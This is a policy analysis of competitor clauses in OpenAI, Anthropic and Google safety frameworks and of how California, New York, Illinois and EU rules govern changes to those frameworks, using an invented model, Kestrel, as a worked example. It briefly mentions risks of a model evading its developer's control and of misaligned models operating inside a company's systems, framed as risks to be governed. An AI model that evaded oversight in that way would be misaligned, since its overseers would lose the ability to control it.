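Suppose Kestrel, the invented biology model, belongs to OpenAI, which rates it High. OpenAI plans to filter questions and answers, ban accounts that keep asking about pathogens, and check the identity of anyone who wants detailed laboratory help. The identity checks will not be ready until September. In June a rival releases Heron, which is about as good at biology and has only a simple filter on questions. OpenAI considers releasing Kestrel at once, without the identity checks.

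OpenAI first has to confirm that Heron is High and poorly protected. It can test Heron as any customer can, but when Heron fails to answer, OpenAI may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filter blocked the answer. It also cannot see whether the rival monitors accounts in the background. Both questions would be much easier to answer if the rival had published Heron's weights, because OpenAI could then run the model without the filter. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree with the finding, and the framework does not define "rigorously".

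Next, OpenAI has to judge whether releasing Kestrel without identity checks would meaningfully increase the overall risk. The release adds little risk if attackers would all have used Heron instead, but more if some of them only use the product they already pay for, or if Kestrel is better at explaining why an experiment failed. OpenAI makes this assessment itself too, and does not say how large an increase would count as meaningful.

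Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the change. But the clause sets no deadline, so the acknowledgement might come after the release.

Kestrel's remaining safeguards would probably count as more protective than Heron's, and any margin would be enough. The comparison would be harder if Heron blocked more questions while Kestrel caught more repeat offenders, because someone would have to weigh one kind of protection against the other. OpenAI must share information to support its claim, but the framework does not specify with whom, so a confidential briefing for a government agency might be enough. Independent testers could compare how well the two models resist jailbreaks, but not how well each company monitors its users.

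OpenAI would make the final decision through its usual internal procedure. The duty to "keep" Kestrel's safeguards above Heron's suggests that OpenAI would have to improve them if Heron's improved. But if the rival withdrew Heron, the clause would not require OpenAI to restore the identity checks.

OpenAI may not need the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it weighs is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The group could therefore count Heron as a reason to accept weaker protection for Kestrel under the ordinary test. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases, but under that test it has no specific duty to announce that it has lowered its requirements or to show that Kestrel is better protected than Heron. This is a more serious weakness than the clause's vague wording, because it lets OpenAI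 use the same argument without meeting the clause's four conditions.

### Anthropic's earlier footnote

In its first policy, Anthropic refused to excuse its own models by pointing to other companies' models, and it envisioned loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. GovAI traces the broader exception to the policy's October 2024 second version. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the opening of that version's new footnote, which was still there in version 2.2. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to it.

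The footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a dangerous rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

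Anthropic's footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause in three ways. Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival, it did not have to keep its safeguards above the rival's level, and it assumed that it would add little risk, whereas OpenAI has to assess how its change would affect risk. But Anthropic would have had to seek regulation, and OpenAI does not. Anthropic attached the footnote to its sentence on policy changes, which suggests that its board would have had to approve any lowering of safeguards.

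### The three scenarios in Anthropic's current policy

As GovAI describes it, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. Since version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic lists the cases in Appendix A of version 3.4.

| Scenario | What the evidence must show | What Anthropic must do | Whether it must delay |
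|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
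| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has raised since version 3.0. Neither duty to delay applies to Kestrel unless it can transform AI research, however dangerous its biological capabilities are.

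When Anthropic is in the lead, the size of the lead limits the delay. If the company is five months ahead and stops regarding its lead as significant at two months, the delay can last about three months at most, even if the company still has no strong argument for safety. Anthropic does not define a significant lead.

The duty to match careful competitors is fragile because it requires all of them to be careful. Suppose four competitors are close to a highly capable model, and Anthropic thinks each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four do is

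0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

which is hardly strong evidence. If even one competitor close behind Anthropic has weak safeguards, neither duty to delay applies. This is the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to deal with, so the gap is deliberate.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason for caution. The duties to delay now apply only when the evidence is clear or strong, so doubt about competitors makes them less likely to apply.

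### When marginal risk plays a major role

Outside these scenarios, Anthropic can decide to go ahead partly because other developers' models already pose similar risks. If it also finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

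The requirement for approval is the strongest outside check in any of the three companies' competitor clauses, because the trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. Its weak point is the word "major". The policy does not say who decides whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides questions of interpretation. The Trust approves a report, and Anthropic publishes reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so it is unclear whether a model ready for release between two reports would have to wait.

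Anthropic promises to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Neither OpenAI nor Google makes an equivalent promise in its competitor clause.

### Google's terms

Google addresses what competitors do in several parts of its framework. In the overview of version 3.1, it writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This passage explains Google's thinking and does not by itself release the company from any commitment, but three later terms have practical effects.

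When Google judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether another public model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards. It may also find its security adequate if it is at least as strong as that of models with similar abilities. And it may lower its recommended security level for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

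Google's terms are easier to use than OpenAI's clause because Google does not have to confirm anything rigorously or tell the public that a competitor's weakness affected its decision. For security, Google may match what other developers do. If every developer used that standard, each could cite the others to justify staying at the same inadequate level.

Google's rules for AI research models are somewhat stricter. Its security rules still allow comparison with other developers, but its list of factors for judging safeguards against misuse and misalignment once such a model is in use leaves out competitors' models. The omission makes sense for misalignment, because a misaligned model inside Google's own systems is no less dangerous if another company has one too.

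### How safeguards fall

In a simplified example, several developers have a clause like OpenAI's. Alder's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, Birch's stop 90%, and those of Cedar, a careless third developer, stop 40%. Each company may lower its safeguards to one percentage point above its weakest rival's. The example leaves out the condition about overall risk for now.

Without Cedar, Alder is allowed to drop only to 91%, just above Birch, and Birch is not allowed to drop at all, because its only rival is already above it. The duty to stay above the rival therefore works well between two careful developers.

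Once Cedar is included, Alder and Birch may both drop to 41%. If Cedar weakens its safeguards to 20%, they may drop to 21%. The least careful developer determines how far the others may drop, however careful they were to begin with.

Whether this causes more harm depends on how attackers choose a model. The table compares how many of 100 attackers succeed before and after Alder and Birch drop to 41%. The last row assumes that attempts are independent.

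| What attackers do | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| All use Cedar's model, the least protected | 60 | 60 |
| Spread themselves evenly over the three models | 25 | 59 |
| Each try all three models in turn | 66 | 93 |

The marginal-risk argument is right in the first row, where Alder's and Birch's safeguards made no difference. In the other two rows, their safeguards prevented a lot of harm even though Cedar was careless all along. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop it from lowering its safeguards in such cases. But to apply the condition, OpenAI has to predict how attackers would behave at a time when lower safeguards would suit it.

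The first row fits the theft of model weights better than it fits misuse by ordinary customers. A well-organised group that wants a powerful model will look for the company that is easiest to rob, whereas a customer who starts asking dangerous questions may well do so on a service they already use.

### How safeguards rise

Anthropic's promise on general upleveling works in the opposite direction. If Alder has made this promise and Birch finds a cheap filter that raises its own score from 90% to 97%, Alder must make a significant effort to reach 97% too. Cedar can't prevent this, because Alder has to respond to any competitor that does better.

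If Birch has made the same promise, Alder's next improvement obliges Birch to respond, and the two can keep pushing each other to improve until neither is willing to go further. If only Alder has made it, the improvements may stop with Alder's. GovAI thinks the promise supports a "race to the top" and encourages other companies to copy it. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's competitor clauses include such a promise.

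Insider security is a possible test of the promise. Google recommends stronger protection against insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires. If Anthropic had strong evidence that Google had put better measures in place, and could copy them at similar cost, it would have to try to do so. The recommendation alone would not be enough, since it does not prove that Google has followed it. Anthropic may already have similar measures.

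Anthropic's promise to match competitors' safeguards has three limits. Anthropic need not delay a model while it catches up, it has nothing to match until a competitor acts first, and it need not copy a safeguard that would cost it more than it cost the competitor. The promise can spread improvements through the industry, even expensive ones, but it gives no company a reason to be the first to adopt the costly security that Anthropic recommends for models that automate AI research.

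### The case against pausing alone

The best argument for competitor clauses is that safety is a collective-action problem. The public is exposed to every developer's models, so one company's restraint only partly protects people, while that company bears nearly all the losses. A company that pauses may lose customers, investors and researchers to less careful rivals. It may also lose influence over regulators and the rest of the industry, as well as access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research. Meanwhile, a developer with weaker protections builds the dangerous model anyway.

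A rough calculation shows how a pause could do harm. Suppose two careful developers each create a 1% risk of catastrophe over the next year, and a careless one creates a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6.9%

If one careful developer pauses and stops adding any risk, the total falls to about 6.0%. But if its staff and customers move to the careless developer, and this raises the careless developer's risk from 5% to 7%, the total becomes

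1 − 0.99 × 0.93 ≈ 7.9%

The world is then less safe than if nobody had paused. With these figures, this happens if the pause raises the careless developer's risk by more than about one percentage point.

GovAI agrees that the collective-action problem is real. It is most serious for a long, open-ended pause, which Anthropic feared its old policy would require. A delay of a few weeks gives rivals much less of an advantage. The collective-action argument is weaker still for safeguards that a company can add without falling behind. If OpenAI released Kestrel with an extra filter, hardly any rival would overtake it as a result. Some users might prefer Heron because it refuses less, but that would hurt OpenAI much less than giving up the lead. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's refusal to promise to pause alone better than it supports the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards.

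### Objections to the clauses

A competitor clause weakens a company's incentive to prepare. If Kestrel's engineers know they must finish the identity checks before release, they have a strong reason to start early, and managers have a reason to pay for the work. If a rival's release might make the checks unnecessary, waiting becomes more attractive. The company also loses a chance to influence others. A pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it considered the risks serious, as GovAI points out, and might have prompted action on the collective-action problem. But GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so the lost influence may be small.

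The company that wants to proceed also decides whether the clause applies. It knows little about its rivals' internal security and has a commercial interest in judging that security to be weak. GovAI warns that relying on such a clause gives a company a perverse incentive to argue that its marginal contribution is small even when it isn't. Approval by the board and the Trust reduces this problem at Anthropic, but the trustees would still depend largely on what the company told them about its competitors.

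There is also the question of what happens when everyone reasons in this way. Suppose each developer treats a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, and measures it from the level that the previous release left behind. After ten releases, total risk has grown by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The total is 63% higher, even though nobody has made a large addition. OpenAI and Google avoid this problem in their biology thresholds by comparing a model's help with a fixed baseline, but their competitor clauses use a baseline that moves.

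The clauses contain no good answer to this objection. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk would at least make the growth visible, but would not limit it.

If one company cannot solve the problem, the obvious remedy is a rule for all of them. Anthropic accepts this, writing that third parties with authority over every relevant developer would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. GovAI replied that Anthropic seemed to be doing less to obtain stronger regulation than its own reasoning called for, though it recognised that the political environment was difficult.

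### Whether anyone has used a clause

None of the three companies appears to have announced it was relying on a competitor clause. Anthropic did not invoke its old footnote when it withdrew its commitment to pause, and in July 2026 it still wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it was adjusting its requirements. When it released Astra, it relied on its ordinary standard instead of adjusting them. That standard includes the baseline risk from other companies' models, so competitors may have influenced the decision somewhat. Google could have considered competitors in any of its reviews without telling the public.

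### OpenAI's call for shared limits

In late 2026 OpenAI began to argue for rules that would stop caution from putting a developer at a disadvantage. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

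In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious developers are not left behind. It said it had paused some of its own work in September "at a real competitive cost".

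The collective-action argument can also support a shared standard. OpenAI's 2025 clause reserved the right to lower its safeguards when a rival was careless, whereas a shared standard would require the rival to raise its own. In the example above, Cedar would have to reach the common minimum before it could proceed, so Alder and Birch would have no reason to go below it.

A shared standard needs a common way to compare models, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and models that predict better have lower scores. If every developer had to report its score on the same unseen text, outsiders could compare models without relying on each company's opinion of its rivals. But perplexity is an indirect measure of danger. A model may learn to carry out cyberattacks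 during later training without getting any better at predicting text, and the score doesn't measure its safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would need a separate test.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This overstates OpenAI's wording, because a developer that could not demonstrate sufficient safeguards would have to stop at the next threshold. But Downes's description is close to the truth for now. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. A developer like Cedar could ignore the standard, and OpenAI's framework would still allow OpenAI to respond by lowering its own safeguards.

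## What the laws require when a framework is changed

Kestrel's developer could loosen its framework within days under any of the three companies' own procedures. State laws in the US and a European Union code now add disclosure duties, but none of them requires the developer to ask anyone's permission. The European rules do, however, hold the developer to a standard that it cannot remove by editing its framework.

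### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts only three kinds of incident:

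- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and risks from internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each. For example, it must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not specify any result that would prevent the release. A developer could therefore raise its thresholds but not delete them altogether.

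One of the ten subjects is how the developer revisits and updates the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end without any change, and the developer need not publish the findings. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, the same period OpenAI allows itself in its Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 does not require the developer to give advance notice or send the new text to any state agency.

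SB 53 does not define "material modification", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Deleting a promise to delay a release would surely count and fixing a spelling mistake would not, but the cases in between could be hard to judge. Before the law existed, Anthropic called its 2025 cut to insider security a minor revision. A company that took the same view under SB 53 might decide that it did not have to justify the change publicly.

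SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition also covers the reason a developer gives for revising its framework. The law does not specify how good the reason must be, so "we want to release before our competitors" might be enough. But a developer could be breaking the law if it wrote that new research had made a promise unnecessary, knowing this was untrue.

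Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A developer can incur a penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or failing to report a serious incident, but not just for loosening the framework.

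Employees who work on these risks have some protection if they report concerns to the Attorney General. They can report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, even a danger that the revised framework permits. A report could alert the state to a dangerous release early, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to block the release.

The duty to comply covers the whole framework, including what the developer has written about revisions. If the framework requires the board to approve every change, a change without the board's approval would be a breach. A developer could also commit to waiting ninety days before any loosening took effect. If that wait also applied to removing the commitment itself, the developer could not escape it overnight. None of the three companies has done this. SB 53 gives them a reason not to, because the state can penalise them for breaking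 any specific promise they add.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits one argument from marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Kestrel's developer could therefore argue that one of Kestrel's answers falls outside the definition because a textbook contains similar information, but not because Heron, the rival model in the earlier example, gives a similar answer. This affects which risks the framework must address but does not stop the developer from including a competitor clause.

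### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a developer that loosens its framework before then does not have to explain the change to the state.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rules on revision almost word for word, including the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification and its justification. The required content differs mainly in that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California asks only how the developer "approaches" them. New York might therefore object if a company replaced a precise procedure with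 a vague one, but not if it replaced a strict procedure with a lenient one that was equally precise.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The limits were originally ten times higher, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if those details change materially, so deleting a safety promise would not require a new statement.

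The office can write rules to carry out the Act, which expressly allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. It may also consider other reporting and publication duties, which might include earlier notice of a revision. The Act does not expressly give the office power to reject a revision.

Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the other two, with the same maximum penalties as New York's. It is the first of the three to require third-party audits of large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the duties on frameworks and audits start only on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both firms think the three laws together amount to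 a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country.

### The EU's binding duty and its voluntary code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. The EU's Code of Practice describes one way to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other suitable means.

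A company that left the Code would therefore still have to mitigate systemic risk. Even for companies that stay, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Code requires more of a framework than the state laws do. For most risks, including all those it lists by name, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin, in case tests have missed a capability or attackers get around a safeguard.

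Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. This is the Code's most important rule for a company that wants to loosen its framework. The company cannot remove the rule by editing its framework. It can change its own test of what is acceptable, but it must justify the new test.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories must keep their frameworks up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. A signatory would have to explain even a revision it considered minor, because the Code does not limit this requirement to material changes.

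A signatory must also assess its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that it is failing to follow the framework. The assessment must cover the year ahead and record every case in which the company did not follow its framework, with the reasons. If the company sees a risk of future breaches, it must plan how to prevent them. It could conclude that the safeguards need more staff or that a commitment in the framework was too strict.

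The requirement that a framework be state of the art limits how far a company can loosen it, but that limit can move. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as best at the time, and the state of the art presumably shifts with the industry too. Since 2025, Anthropic has withdrawn its general commitment to pause, and Google has removed its sentence about putting a model on hold. As more companies do this, it becomes harder to argue that a state-of-the-art framework must include such a promise. The Code's security duties also depend on other developers' models, because they don't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

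### What the AI Office receives and what it can do

A company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, access to an unredacted copy of its framework or an update within five business days of the text being "confirmed". Under the Code, a text is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedure requires. At Anthropic, for example, the five days would start when the board approved a revision.

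The AI Office also receives a Model Report by the time a company puts a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion, and how it decided to proceed. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. A signatory generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

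The Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary of its framework and of any updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no separate deadline for publication.

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

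Article 101 of the AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### Deleting a promise to delay

Suppose Kestrel's developer has promised to delay any model that crosses the company's biology threshold until the safeguards are ready. The promise is in the document that each law covers, which is not always a company's best-known policy. Kestrel has crossed the threshold, but its identity checks will not be ready until September. On Tuesday 1 June 2027, the board deletes the promise, and the company wants to release Kestrel the next day.

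If the developer had released Kestrel on Monday without the safeguard, it would have broken its own framework, and California and New York could each have sought a penalty. The same release on Wednesday does not break the framework, because the developer has since revised it.

In California, the developer has until 1 July to publish the new text and its justification. It does not have to file either with the state, nobody can refuse the change, and SB 53 does not stop the new text from applying immediately. When it releases Kestrel, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Readers could therefore learn on 2 June that Kestrel is dangerous, but not learn until 1 July that the developer had dropped its promise to wait.

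The prohibition on misleading statements may shorten that gap. If the old framework is still on the company's website on 2 June, a reader would conclude that Kestrel's safeguards must be ready. The Attorney General could argue that this misleads the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company might reply that it wrote the promise in good faith, but that is a weak defence for leaving it online after the board deleted it from the framework. A careful lawyer would advise publishing the new text before the release.

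New York's deadline would also be 1 July, and the new text could apply just as quickly. By then the state's new office might have made a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The current Act would not require the developer to send the office anything about the deletion.

If the developer has signed the EU Code, it must record the deletion and the reason for it in the changelog and give the AI Office access to the new framework by 8 June. It must also provide a Model Report, or at least the interim version, when it releases Kestrel in the EU. The AI Office does not have to approve either document first.

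It is less clear whether the developer could release Kestrel in the EU on 2 June. Under the Code, a signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. If this rule also applies to revisions, the earliest date is 15 June, and the AI Office would have the new text a week before the release. But the rule is in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updates does not repeat it. The Code also mentions updates separately when it sets the five-day deadline, which suggests that "Framework" alone means the original. However, the Code also states that it should be read in a way that serves its aim of reducing systemic risk, and a two-week rule would do little for that aim if a company could rewrite the text the day before a release. The wording better supports applying the rule only to the original framework, so a signatory probably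 does not have to wait two weeks after a revision.

Whatever the date, the developer still has to show that Kestrel's risks are acceptable without the identity checks. The old framework makes this harder, because the AI Office can compare the two versions and ask why the developer no longer needs in June a safeguard it considered necessary in May. The developer might have a good answer, such as a new filter that does the same job. If it has no good answer, the Commission could investigate and eventually recall Kestrel. That threat might persuade the company to wait until September, even though no official had told it to. The state laws create much less of this pressure, because they do not require the risk to be acceptable.

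A developer that had not signed the Code would not have to give the AI Office a changelog or meet the five-day deadline. It would still have to mitigate systemic risk under the AI Act and satisfy the Commission in some other way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | How the developer approaches ten subjects | How it handles the same ten subjects, in detail | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, and a justified test of acceptable risk |
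| Advance notice of a revision | None; publication within 30 days if material | None; publication within 30 days if material | None; AI Office gets access within five business days of approval |
| Outside approval | None | None | None |
| Limits on loosening | The ten subjects must remain, and the stated reasons must not mislead | Same, with more detail on each subject | The framework must stay state of the art, and the company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

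The state laws are lenient by design. Legislators in California and New York wrote that they intended to create more transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason to let developers write their own thresholds, since a legislature could hardly have kept up with Anthropic's repeated redefinitions of automated AI research. But it doesn't justify letting the public wait up to 30 days for an explanation, because a company that has just approved a new text already has the text and should know why it approved it.

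### Federal action against the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. The order did not itself repeal any state law, and New York and Illinois finished their own AI laws in 2026.

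Congress could override the state laws, which the order could not do. A bipartisan House draft would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The state laws appear to stand, since these were only proposals and in late October the American Enterprise Institute still described the three states as governing the most powerful models. If Congress did override them, American developers could no longer even have to explain a revision within 30 days, unless the federal law contained a similar rule.

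## Which document the law enforces, and how a breach is judged

SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework, but the developer chooses which document counts as that framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for legal purposes while keeping their better-known policies. If Kestrel's developer breaks or deletes a promise, the legal consequences depend partly on which document contained it.

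### The legal framework documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI uses it for both SB 53 and the EU Code, and keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

The legal document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. It sorts models into three tiers for most kinds of risk, and its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Framework's Critical threshold. But OpenAI does not tie particular safeguards to any tier. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in every case. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, along with its approach to manipulation.

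Anthropic outlined its plans for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". This may have surprised some readers, because when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, and gave the Responsible Scaling Policy as its first example.

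Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which has a threshold in its current voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. But the legal document seems to promise less about safeguards. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. She was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and follow their safety policies.

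It is unclear which document Google relies on under SB 53. If it is the Frontier Safety Framework, Google must publish a justification when it materially loosens the framework, and risks a penalty if it breaches it. If Google has a separate legal document, as the other two companies do, loosening or breaching the Frontier Safety Framework would not automatically have either consequence.

### One promise in each pair

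OpenAI's strictest rule, the halt on developing a Critical model, is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the legal document. The nearest passage in the legal document allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that development must otherwise stop, but OpenAI says explicitly only that it will not deploy the model.

OpenAI could therefore delete the halt from the Preparedness Framework without having to publish a justification under SB 53. It has promised to keep the legal document up to date with its internal policies, but that document has no matching sentence to change.

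Anthropic's firmest remaining promise about safeguards is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it commits not to weaken its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. If Gallagher is right about which document the law enforces, Anthropic could withdraw that promise without giving the notice that SB 53 requires, though its own policy would still oblige it to publish the new version.

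| Company | Promise in the better-known policy | Closest text in the legal document | Must it justify loosening the promise under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| Anthropic | Keep protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong | Risk tiers without binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Probably not |
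| Google | Approve a safety case before the external release of a model at a critical level for misuse | Unclear which document applies | Only if the Frontier Safety Framework is its legal document |

SB 53 also covers the voluntary policies to a limited extent, because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model while its website still promised a halt, the Attorney General could argue that the promise misled the public. That would be a harder case than a failure to follow the legal framework, because OpenAI could reply that it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

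The EU rules may also be stricter than they look, because OpenAI's public document only summarizes the framework that the AI Office can see in full. If the full version includes the halt, OpenAI would have to record its deletion in a changelog for the AI Office.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document matters more when a company breaks a promise than when it deletes one. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so the law did not require a justification, but Anthropic published a long one the same day. If the commitment had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have deleted it just as quickly, but until then the state could have sought a penalty for any breach.

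### Why the companies keep two documents

Both companies say the laws' definitions differ from their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 has a lower threshold. If a model helped someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, the law would clearly cover it, but it might not be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy focused on its most important measures rather than expand it to cover every legal duty.

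OpenAI similarly says that its legal document covers only models that meet the laws' definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no such cut-off. If OpenAI found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing power, the model could fall outside the legal document and still be High or Critical under the Preparedness Framework.

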